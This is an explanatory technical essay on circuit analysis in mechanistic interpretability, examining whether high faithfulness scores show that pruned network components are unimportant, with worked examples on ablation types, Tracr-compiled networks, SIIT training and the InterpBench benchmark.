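# Whether high faithfulness scores show that pruned components of a neural network are unimportant

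## What a faithfulness score measures and what pruning claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. In circuit analysis, one of its main methods, a researcher picks a narrow behaviour, prunes as much of the network as possible while preserving that behaviour, and offers what remains, the circuit, as the explanation. The researcher checks the circuit with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the pruned network still matches the original. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, regard faithfulness as the justification for studying circuits at all, since an unfaithful circuit could lead to misleading conclusions about the full network.

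Researchers may also conclude from a high score that the parts they removed were unimportant, because the network works without them. Whether this follows depends on what "unimportant" means and how the score is calculated.

### A transformer as a graph of components

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. The network has several layers between its input and output. Each typically contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, made up of many neurons), which processes the information at each position separately.

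Each head and each MLP layer adds its output to a running total that later parts read, so the input to any part is the sum of the earlier parts' outputs. This lets researchers draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and a connection from each node to every later one. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A component is any part of the graph that a researcher can switch off separately: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a connection between two of these.

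A circuit is the set of components that the researcher keeps after pruning and offers as the explanation of a behaviour. The residue is everything outside it. The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and then break off just after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, each at particular positions in the sentence. That is 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position; the other 98.9% are residue. (They left the MLP layers running throughout, so their score is silent on whether the task needs those.)

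Switching a component off means ablating it, which is to replace its output with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. Researchers commonly use three replacement values:

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, for example the same sentence with different names.

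### How researchers compute the score

A faithfulness score measures how close a network's outputs are in two runs on the same input. In one run the network is intact. In the other, the researcher ablates the whole residue and lets the circuit's components compute as usual. However, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that those components now receive partly replaced inputs and so do not work under their normal conditions.

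The percentage of logit difference recovered suits tasks with one right answer and one obvious wrong one. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer ("Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John"). Write $\Delta_M(x)$ for its value in the full network on prompt $x$, and $\Delta_C(x)$ for its value when the residue is ablated and only circuit $C$ still works normally. Then

$$\text{logit difference recovered} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\Delta_M(x)]} \times 100,$$

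where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the prompts in the dataset. For Wang and colleagues the full network's average was 3.56 and the circuit fell 0.46 short of it, which gives 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%. A value above 100% means that the pruned network favours the right answer by a wider margin than the full network does. A negative value means that it favours the wrong answer.

The other formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It takes in every token the network could output and needs no chosen wrong answer. With $p_M(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the full network gives to token $y$, and $p_C(y \mid x)$ for the pruned network's probability,

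$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_y p_M(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_C(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Geng and colleagues average it over the prompts and negate the result, so a higher score again means a closer match.

To see how the formulas behave, suppose a network can only answer "Mary" or "John", and a researcher tests a circuit on two prompts.

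| | Logit difference, full network | Logit difference, residue ablated | Recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 0.07 |
| Prompt 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 200% | 0.13 |
| Both prompts | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% | 0.10 |

The logit difference recovered is 100%, even though ablating the residue halved the margin on one prompt and doubled it on the other. The KL score does reflect the change, because a divergence is never negative, so a deviation on one prompt cannot offset a deviation on another. With two possible answers, a logit difference of 4.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.982 for the right name, and 2.0 to 0.881. The divergence on the first prompt is therefore 0.982 × ln(0.982/0.881) + 0.018 × ln(0.018/0.119), or about 0.07.

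Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found something similar in a real circuit when they recomputed the IOI score prompt by prompt in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The interquartile range was as high as 50%, and a few prompts had recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full network's own logit difference was close to zero. They concluded that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. They also got substantially higher scores when they took the percentage for each prompt and then averaged than when they divided one average by the other (in the table above, 125% instead of 100%).

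Some researchers also subtract a baseline. Hanna and colleagues compute $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the pruned network's performance, $b$ the full network's, and $b'$ the full network's performance on altered inputs that point to a different answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula, but its baseline is the performance of a network with every node ablated. The correction can be large. If a circuit scores 2.0, the full network 3.0, and a fully ablated network 1.0, the plain ratio is 67% and the corrected figure is 50%.

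### Three things "unimportant" can mean

Someone who reports a high score and calls the residue unimportant could be making any of three claims:

- (a) Ablating the whole residue at once, with this replacement value, leaves the average output on this dataset unchanged.
- (b) Ablating any part of the residue, alone or together with parts of the circuit, changes nothing that the circuit does not predict.
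- (c) The residue plays no part in the algorithm that the network runs.

"Predict" in claim (b) covers every combination of components that could be switched off. If the circuit is the full explanation, switching off a few residue components should do nothing, and switching off part of the circuit should do the same damage to the full network as it does to the circuit on its own. Claim (c) concerns the intact network in normal use. Ablation experiments can support or undermine claim (c), but none of them is a direct observation of it.

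The score measures only (a). All runs used to calculate $\Delta_M$ have the entire residue switched on, and those for $\Delta_C$ have it all switched off. No run removes part of the circuit. A residue of 20 components has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, on-and-off settings, and the score uses two of them. It also uses one type of replacement value and one set of prompts, and the researcher averages the results into a single number.

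Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which (a) is true and the other claims are false. A network contains two identical, parallel sub-circuits and outputs the right answer if either one computes it. A researcher keeps one and prunes the other. Faithfulness is perfect, but the network uses the pruned sub-circuit, so (c) is false. If the researcher then ablates the kept sub-circuit, the full network still works while the proposed circuit fails, so (b) is false too. Wang and colleagues devised a further test, completeness, for this situation. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) draws the same distinction more generally. Faithfulness establishes how much performance a circuit can support, but not how much the intact network depends on it.

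A low score also does not prove that the pruned components were doing anything for the task. Later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a fixed offset, and replacing that output with zeros removes the offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected that this was one reason. Hanna and colleagues warn that zeros can fall so far outside a network's normal range that the network breaks even when the ablated parts are unimportant.

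### Why people who prune want more than claim (a)

Wang and colleagues write that understanding a network's mechanisms helps people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, find and fix its errors, and understand behaviour that emerges in training. Each of these uses needs a stronger claim than that a particular ablation preserves a particular average. An engineer who repairs an error by editing the circuit relies on (b), because pruned components that compensate for the edit would undo the repair. A forecast for unfamiliar inputs relies on (c), or at least on the pruned components staying irrelevant outside the test set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that components outside a circuit may still handle edge cases or make the computation more robust, and a test on typical prompts is unlikely to reveal either role.

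The move from (a) to a stronger claim appears in the pruning tools themselves. ACDC, the pruning algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output and tries to delete one connection at a time. If a deletion raises the KL divergence from the full network by less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm makes the deletion permanent, and a comment in the published pseudocode labels the connection "unimportant". But the algorithm has only tested that connection in a network from which it had already deleted many others. In one experiment, the order in which it tried the connections affected the result. The threshold also applies to each deletion and not to the total, so a thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by slightly less than $\tau$ can together raise it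 by almost $1{,}000\,\tau$. Conmy and colleagues want to know whether the method finds the subgraph that corresponds to the network's underlying algorithm, and they describe their metrics for this as imperfect.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, pruned them separately for each task using mean ablation, and called the resulting circuits necessary and sufficient. In an appendix, they write that anyone who hopes to draw safety guarantees from an explanation needs a procedure to validate it, and that any component the explanation treats as irrelevant should be replaceable with any value it took during pretraining. They found this standard much harder to meet than mean ablation.

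They also make the best case for trusting the easier test. Replacing a component's output with its mean can push the network into a state it would never normally reach, but this should damage performance far more often than improve it, so mean ablation is unlikely to give a bad circuit a high score. The argument is reasonable for accidental improvements, but it does not cover a residue that duplicates the circuit's work, because the score would then stay high without any accident. Their second check is therefore stronger evidence. They ablated the circuit and left the residue running, and performance collapsed. In the toy case with two sub-circuits, the same check would have detected the pruned one. The check shows that the residue cannot do the task alone, but a residue that does part of the work would still pass.

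### Why the test needs a network with a known circuit

The open question, then, is how good (a) is as evidence for (c). Evidence is strong when it would be rare if the claim were false, so the quantity to know is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{residue plays no part})}{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{residue plays a part})}.$$

Suppose that 95 of 100 correct circuits get a high faithfulness score, and so do 5 of 100 circuits that lack something the network needs. A high score is then 19 times as likely for a correct circuit as for a defective one, so a researcher who started with even odds should be 95% confident, after seeing a high score, that the pruned components are unimportant. If 60 of the 100 defective circuits score high instead, the ratio drops to about 1.6 and the confidence to 61%, even though the researcher's own circuit could have the same score in both cases.

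Researchers cannot count these cases in an ordinary trained network, because they would first need to know which components take part in the algorithm to sort circuits into correct and defective ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) write in *INTERPBENCH* that a protocol for checking circuits is valid if it separates true circuits from false ones in practice, but that the true circuits of the networks people care about are unknown.

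The usual substitute is a circuit that experts worked out by hand. Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC partly by comparing its results with such circuits. On a task in which GPT-2 small must name a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 manually. This is encouraging, but the earlier researchers had also relied on replacing activations and observing the output, so the two methods could agree even if both missed the same components. Miller and colleagues add that overlap with a manual circuit can mislead whenever the researchers who found it used a different type of ablation from the method being tested.

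A network with a known circuit removes this obstacle. Because it was built or trained to follow a given algorithm, researchers know which components carry out the task before they run an ablation. They can prune a component that the algorithm needs and see whether the score falls. If it stays high, (a) holds and (c) is false, with no further interpretation needed. Repeating this test over many networks and circuits gives the two rates in the ratio above, at least for networks of that type. A single clear failure is enough to show that a high score does not prove the residue unimportant. The rates are harder to apply to natural networks, which may contain more or less duplication than constructed ones.

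All of this depends on the label being correct. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty that applies when replacing a component outside the intended circuit changes the output. They note that components outside the circuit can still contribute a constant.

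## How networks with known circuits are built and how far their labels hold

The most direct way to get a correct label is to write the algorithm first and derive the network's weights from it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does this with a compiler that translates a program into transformer weights without training. The resulting labels are exact, but the networks look little like trained ones. Later methods instead train the network to follow the program, which makes the network more realistic but leaves its label less certain.

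### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. It turns an elementwise operation, which changes the value at each position separately, into an MLP layer. It turns a select-aggregate operation, which chooses which positions each position reads from and averages the values there, into an attention head.

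Lindner and colleagues' main example is a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

| Line of the program | What it computes | Component |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1 where the token is "x", otherwise 0 | MLP in layer 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | For each position, the positions up to and including it | Attention head in layer 2 (where it looks) |
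| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | The average of `is_x` over those positions | The same head (what it outputs) |

For the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiled network has two layers, each with attention followed by an MLP. The program does not use the attention in layer 1 or the MLP in layer 2, so these add nothing to the running total that connects the components. We therefore know without an ablation experiment that the circuit consists of the MLP in layer 1 and the attention head in layer 2.

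Tracr builds each block from a library of hand-designed parts and gives each variable a separate place in the running total. In this network, the running total holds 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

This makes the weights unrealistic. Lindner and colleagues note that trained networks store information more compactly than compiled ones and probably use the same dimensions for several purposes. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that attention in these networks is always "hard", meaning that a head either reads from a position or ignores it, and that the compiler often produces more layers than the program needs. RASP also cannot express a component that makes one token slightly more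 likely than another, although circuits in real language models often work like that.

The main problem for research on faithfulness scores is the residue, which outputs nothing in the example above and so contains nothing a score could miss. Lindner and colleagues advise treating any evaluation on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a method, not as full validation.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to squeeze the running total into fewer dimensions and left all other weights fixed. The training loss penalised wrong outputs and differences between the original and compressed networks' outputs at each layer. The network for the fraction of "x" tokens shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 and worked as well as before. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its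 layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The original network had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed one learned to encode the position as a single quantity.

The compiler's labels no longer described that network exactly, even though almost all of its answers were correct. A training method meant to preserve a label therefore has to check more than the network's answers.

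### Interchange intervention training

Interchange intervention training (IIT) adds such a check. Atticus Geiger and others proposed it in 2022, and Gupta and colleagues build on it. The researcher takes an algorithm, such as a compiled Tracr network, and assigns each of its variables to one or more components of a new network. These components are called aligned, and the rest unaligned. Training uses resample ablation, here called a swap. The new network runs on one input, the base, while an aligned component outputs what it would have output on another input, the source. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and trains the network to match the algorithm's output.

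Write $\mathrm{swap}_M(b, s, V)$ for the output of $M$ on base $b$ when $V$ takes its value from source $s$. With $A$ for the algorithm, $N$ for the network and $\Pi(V)$ for the components assigned to variable $V$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{swap}_A(b, s, V),\ \mathrm{swap}_N(b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where Loss is an ordinary measure of error, such as the squared difference, and training draws a variable $V$ at random each time.

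Suppose the algorithm computes the fraction of opening brackets in a string and subtracts the fraction of closing brackets. The base "(())" has fractions of 1/2 and 1/2, so the algorithm outputs 0. The source "((()" has fractions of 3/4 and 1/4. If only the opening fraction comes from the source, the algorithm outputs 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. No string of four brackets has that answer, so the network cannot learn it from ordinary examples. To output 1/4, it has to keep the opening fraction in the assigned component and the closing fraction somewhere else.

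However, IIT never swaps an unaligned component. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three nodes, only one of them aligned. The network can have perfect accuracy, and its aligned node can respond correctly to every swap, while the unaligned nodes still affect the output. For example, this happens if the aligned node A outputs $3x$, node B outputs $x + 2$, node C outputs $-x$, and the network adds the three together. The base input is $x = 4$ and the source input is $x = 1$.

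| Run | A | B | C | Output | Output the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 12 | 6 | −4 | 14 | 14 |
| A swapped | 3 | 6 | −4 | 5 | 5 |
| B swapped | 12 | 3 | −4 | 11 | 14 |
| B and C swapped | 12 | 3 | −1 | 14 | 14 |

IIT tests only the runs in the top two rows, and the network passes both for any pair of numbers. Let $u(x)$ be the sum of B's and C's outputs on input $x$. After A is swapped, the network outputs $3s + u(b)$, which equals the required $3s + 2$ for every base only if $u$ is always 2. So IIT fixes the sum of the two outputs but not each output individually.

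A faithfulness score uses the run in the bottom row of the table. Keeping A and ablating the rest gives exactly the right output, although B and C each carry information about $x$ into the sum. If the label came from IIT, the resulting high score would count as a success for the test.

### The strictness loss

Strict Interchange Intervention Training, or SIIT, is the fix that Gupta and colleagues propose. It keeps the IIT loss and adds a second one for unaligned components:

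$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{swap}_N(b, s, U)\big).$$

Here $U$ is one unaligned component, drawn at random, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. The network should still answer the base correctly when $U$'s output is replaced with its output on the source. In the example, swapping B gives 11 instead of 14, so the squared-error loss is 9. Training can remove this loss only by making B and C constant. A third loss, computed without a swap, keeps the network accurate in normal use.

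The losses partly conflict. In a sweep over four tasks, Gupta and colleagues got the best results when the strictness loss had half the weight of the other two. Unaligned components affected the output more often when the weight was lower, and aligned components followed the algorithm less well when it was higher. For the 16 networks in their main evaluation, they set the weight separately for each task, between 0.4 and 10, and trained until validation accuracy was 100% under both kinds of swap.

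To compare SIIT with IIT, they then trained a second set of networks in the same way but with a strictness weight of zero. They measured each component's node effect, the share of inputs on which swapping that component makes the answer wrong. For tasks with a numerical answer, a change of 0.05 or more counts as wrong. Across seven randomly chosen tasks, the IIT networks consistently had high node effects outside the intended circuit, while the SIIT networks had low ones, close to those of the compiled originals. In a component-by-component comparison across all 16 tasks, several unaligned components also had much larger effects under IIT than under SIIT.

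In 12 of the 16 SIIT networks, no unaligned component has a node effect above zero after rounding to two decimals. The highest value in the other four is 0.09, in the network for the fraction of "x" tokens, even though that network had the highest strictness weight. In 11 of the networks, every component in the circuit has an effect of 1.00.

The remaining five are less clear-cut. In a network that extracts the unique tokens from a string, half of the circuit's components have an effect of 0.14 or less. In one that copies its input unchanged, at least one circuit component has an effect of 0.00. If a researcher pruned that component and the score didn't drop, they would learn nothing about the score, because the component makes no difference on its own. Experiments that remove a needed component on purpose should pick one with a large measured effect and not rely on the label alone.

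SIIT networks are also more realistic than compiled ones on both measures Gupta and colleagues tried. For the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, they compared the distribution of weights in one MLP with that in a network trained only to give correct answers. The KL divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network. They also ran the pruning algorithm ACDC at various thresholds and recorded how accuracy changed. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation between these changes and those in ordinarily trained networks was 0.57 for compiled networks and 0.80 for SIIT networks. IIT networks did slightly better on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), possibly because they have fewer constraints, but Gupta and colleagues consider the gap too small to draw a conclusion.

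A network whose weights resemble those of a natural network may still lack its redundancy or shared components, which matter more for faithfulness than similar weights do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* says only that these networks are claimed to be more realistic.

### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench is the collection of networks that Gupta and colleagues released. It has 86 models:

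- 16 models for the main evaluation, all from RASP programs that the researchers generated with GPT-4. Fourteen of them classify tokens or sequences, for example by detecting spam keywords or removing repeated tokens, and two output a number.
- 69 models that they added later. Ten come from further programs of their own and 59 from TracrBench, a separate collection of 121 RASP programs.
- One model for indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John, which follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

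Compiled networks usually have one or two attention heads per layer. The InterpBench versions have up to four, and the researchers assigned each of the program's heads to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. Training could have used the leftover heads, which compiled networks don't have.

The labels apply to whole heads and whole MLP layers. A head has separate parts that determine where it attends and what it copies, and SIIT does not constrain how the work is divided between them. Individual neurons have no labels either. The IOI model's labels are coarser still, since each step of its algorithm corresponds to an entire layer. A researcher testing pruning at the level of neurons, as some recent circuit work does, would need other networks.

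### Swapping many unaligned components at once

The original strictness loss swaps one unaligned component at a time. This allows backup behaviour, in which other components make up for the swapped one. For example, in another network for $3x + 2$, unaligned nodes B and C each pass a copy of $x$ to the aligned node A, which also reads $x$ directly from the input. A uses whichever value it receives from at least two of these three sources.

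With base 4 and source 1, swapping B or C alone leaves A with two 4s and one 1, so the output is still 14. Swapping A itself gives 5, as the algorithm predicts. Every loss is zero. But swapping both B and C leaves A with two 1s, so it outputs 5 when the answer should be 14.

For the 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues changed the loss to rule this out. Each unaligned component now has a 50% chance of being selected, independently of the others, and training swaps all the selected ones together, using the same source:

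$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{swap}_N(b, s, S)\big), \qquad P(U \in S) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{for every unaligned } U.$$

Any two unaligned components are swapped together in a quarter of the draws, so the network above would incur a large loss. In half of the draws only one of the two is swapped, so pairs whose contributions offset each other still raise the loss. Larger groups are swapped together less often. With ten unaligned components, only one draw in 1,024 swaps all ten, which is the case that corresponds to a faithfulness test.

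In the same revision, the researchers also summed the three losses into one instead of updating the weights separately for each, which made training more stable. They adjusted the optimiser's settings to help training converge, and lowered the learning rate as training progressed.

The 16 main models predate all of this. Their labels are based on swapping single components, so they do not rule out backup behaviour within the residue. A correct circuit in one of these models could therefore get a low faithfulness score, because computing the score involves ablating the whole residue at once. Some of the 16 do lose accuracy when the whole residue is ablated, although backup behaviour is only one possible reason.

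### What a label guarantees

For a network that has passed both checks, the label supports two claims about inputs like those used in training: swapping an aligned component changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, and swapping an unaligned component does not change the answer. In the later models, the second claim extends to random groups of unaligned components and almost always holds. One of these models, which counts how often each token occurs, keeps the right answer in 99.62% of such swaps.

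This is good evidence for claim (c), that the residue plays no part in the algorithm, but it falls short of proving it in several ways. An unaligned component may carry no information about the input but still add a constant that the network needs. In the $3x + 2$ network, B could output 2 on every input. Swapping in B's value from the source would then change nothing, because its value on the base is the same, but replacing it with zero would change the output from 14 to 12. Gupta and colleagues found unaligned components that matter under zero ablation.

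The guarantee also covers only the network's top answer, not the probabilities it assigns to all the answers. A swap may make the network less confident without changing its top answer, and a score based on KL divergence would reflect that change. The labels are also not guaranteed to hold outside the training distribution, because components that are constant on that distribution may vary on other inputs.

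Each model also performs only one task, which limits how the components outside its circuit can behave. In a language model, those components contribute to other tasks, and many of them also affect the task being studied slightly. Gupta and colleagues measured node effects in GPT-2 small on 10,000 IOI prompts. Heads in the published circuit had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for heads outside it, and some heads outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. The first MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues did not study, had an effect of 0.999. The effects inside and outside the circuit are much less separated than in most InterpBench models, where the gap is between 1.00 and 0.00.

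Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a worst-case test. They argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results in large ones. This is plausible for methods that rely on ablation alone, but a method can also fail on InterpBench because of how the networks were trained. The researchers found very small gradients in the SIIT networks, possibly because they had trained them to 100%, and suspect that this is why two gradient-based pruning methods did poorly. Lindner and colleagues had raised the same concern about compiled networks, that a method might depend on features that only real networks have. If the faithfulness score fails on InterpBench, researchers therefore need to explain why before concluding that it would fail on other networks.

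### How hard it is to make more of these networks

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) needed more labelled examples than InterpBench offered to train a neural network to recognise circuits. They applied the SIIT procedure to 30 candidate tasks from TracrBench, then reloaded each trained network and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Eight of the 30 passed, 21 failed, and one program did not compile within the time limit.

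The 21 failures show that SIIT often does not produce a working network, at least with the settings that Tan and colleagues used. They do not show that its labels are wrong, because the check tests only the networks' answers. Gupta and colleagues also found that results vary a lot with the task. After a fixed amount of training, the standard deviation of accuracy on unaligned swaps was about 8 percentage points, averaged over the seven tasks they examined. Anyone who builds new networks this way has to test each one, and those that pass may represent the programs that are easiest to learn.

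Tan and colleagues also examined the existing models. They count 84 from RASP programs and two for IOI, whereas Gupta and colleagues report 85 and one. One of the 84 was defective as released. Another 48 each had the same circuit as one of 8 models that Tan and colleagues kept, so these 56 models have at most 8 different circuits among them. Some duplication is expected because many TracrBench programs only change each number separately, for example by doubling or squaring it, and Tracr compiles any such operation into a single MLP layer.

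Estimates of how often a faithfulness score is wrong should count distinct circuits, of which InterpBench has far fewer than 86. If a score fails on a circuit that 20 models share, counting 20 failures would overstate the evidence, and the same applies to successes.

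## What zero, mean and resample ablation leave in place

In the $3x + 2$ network, a component that always outputs 2 passes a swap test but fails a zero-ablation test. Any network can contain components like this, so a faithfulness score depends on the value that replaces the ablated outputs. Each common replacement value removes a different part of a component's contribution. If the network needs only a part that remains, the component looks unimportant.

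### What each replacement value deletes

Choose a reference dataset, and split a component's output on input $x$ into its average over that dataset and its deviation from the average:

$$a(x) = c + v(x), \qquad c = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')].$$

| Ablation | Replacement | Deletes | Keeps | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $c$ and $v(x)$ | Nothing | Later components lose an offset that they rely on |
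| Mean | $c$ | $v(x)$ | $c$ | The average may be a value that no input produces |
| Resample | $c + v(x')$ | $v(x)$ | $c$ | Adds information about another input, $x'$ |

If a component outputs the same value on every input in the reference dataset, $v(x)$ is always zero, and mean and resample ablation both leave the output unchanged. Neither ablation can lower the score, however much the network relies on the component. Testing more prompts from the same dataset or setting a stricter threshold would not reveal this reliance.

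Whether an output counts as constant depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names rather than over the IOI prompts. Each IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging over those would have kept any signal that a name is repeated. The team also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that ablated heads would keep grammatical information. In their test, an ablated head can still signal that the next word is a name, but not which name to output.

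Resample ablation can keep more than the constant part. For IOI, researchers usually take the replacement from a matched prompt. A sentence about Scott and Jeremy at a hospital gets its replacement values from the same sentence about Michael, Anderson and Rachel. The place varies across the dataset but is the same in both sentences, so the ablation keeps information about it. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson therefore call this a partial ablation. They define a total ablation as one whose replacement is independent of the current input.

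They also distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. *Deletion* removes information that the network needed. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. This can make the network treat the input as a different one, or it can give later components a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

A circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a language model that can name the sport a famous athlete plays, shows how much spoofing can matter. Miller and colleagues scored it by how often the network ranks the right sport highest among three. With every component ablated, mean ablation gave roughly 33%, the rate for random guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the source prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and its values pushed the network towards that sport. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation and did far better under mean ablation. (The researchers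 who found this circuit wanted to locate where the network recalls the fact, not to find every component involved, so the low score does not refute them.)

Zero ablation deletes constants, but it can also disrupt a network so badly that the results become hard to interpret. Conmy and colleagues ran their pruning algorithm, ACDC, on a small network that fills in argument names in documentation for Python functions. At the same threshold, ACDC kept 98 connections with resample ablation and 177 with zero ablation, but the larger circuit was less faithful. Its KL divergence from the full network was 3.35, compared with 0.67 for the smaller circuit. The average logit difference was 0.48 for the full network, 0.32 for the smaller circuit and −2.9 for the larger one, which means that the larger circuit favoured wrong answers.

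Even where zero ablation works well, some metrics can miss a component's constant contribution. A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so a researcher who measures only this difference would miss the component under all three types of ablation. A KL score with zero ablation would detect it, because removing the component would shift probability from names to other words.

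### A connection that carries only positions

Tracr's compiled network for the fraction of "x" tokens, known as X-Proportion, has a constant of this kind in its known circuit. Four connections do the work:

- The input passes the tokens to the MLP in layer 1.
- The MLP passes its output, `is_x`, to the attention head in layer 2.
- The input also passes each token's position to this head, which needs the positions to find the tokens up to and including the current one.
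- The head passes the resulting average to the output.

Suppose we ablate the connection from the input to the head on the input "x a c x", with "a x x c" as the source. The connection now carries the wrong tokens, but the head uses only the positions from it. These are 1, 2, 3, 4 in both inputs, so the output is still 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Zero ablation deletes the positions as well. If the head then averaged over all four tokens, for example, it would output 1/2 everywhere, which is wrong for the first and third tokens.

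A researcher who prunes this connection and tests the rest with resample ablation gets a perfect score. Claim (a) is true because ablating the residue leaves the output unchanged. Claim (c) is false because the second line of the program selects tokens by position and cannot run without this information. This counterexample does not depend on noise, unusual prompts or a doubtful label.

The connection also affected a comparison of pruning methods. Conmy and colleagues counted it as part of the correct circuit when they compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which trains a mask that switches components on or off, and head importance scoring, which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect.

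ACDC did poorly with resample ablation on two compiled networks, X-Proportion and one that reverses a list. With zero ablation, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold.

Miller and colleagues traced the problem to how the correct circuit had been labeled. They redefined it as the connections that matter under resample ablation, which excludes the connection that carries positions. They also modified subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to ablate connections individually. Both methods had originally ablated whole components, and Conmy and colleagues had kept every connection between components that came out as important, even if the connection itself was unimportant. With these changes, all three methods recovered the redefined circuit perfectly in both networks.

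This result suggests that the pruning methods worked correctly and found everything that resample ablation can detect, but the pruned connection is still necessary. The perfect match came from changing the label to fit the ablation. A researcher studying a natural network has no label to change and may not know that a constant is missing.

A researcher can also expose the connection by varying positions. Conmy and colleagues randomised the position information in the source inputs because they otherwise failed to recover any component that depends on position alone. This works when the researcher already suspects which constant matters. In a language model, the candidates include sentence length, grammar, topic, language and the type of word that comes next.

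### Effects of single components in InterpBench

Compiled networks contain little besides their circuits, so they cannot show how often zero, mean and resample ablation give different results for other components. Gupta and colleagues measured the node effect of every component in their 16 main InterpBench networks under all three types of ablation. They had trained these networks with swaps, so the labels should agree with resample ablation, and mean and zero ablation are the independent checks. The table gives the range of effects in four of the networks.

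| Network | Components | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects spam keywords (case 20) | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| | Outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Opening minus closing brackets (case 4) | In the circuit | 0.71–0.99 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.82–0.98 |
| | Outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Copies its input (case 8) | In the circuit | 0.00–1.00 | 0.00–0.79 | 0.35 |
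| | Outside it | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fraction of "x" tokens (case 3) | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.72–0.97 |
| | Outside it | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.43 |

Across all 16 networks, resample and mean ablation give very similar results for components outside the circuit. Both show effects above zero in the same four networks, with none above 0.09. Zero ablation shows effects outside the circuit in eight networks.

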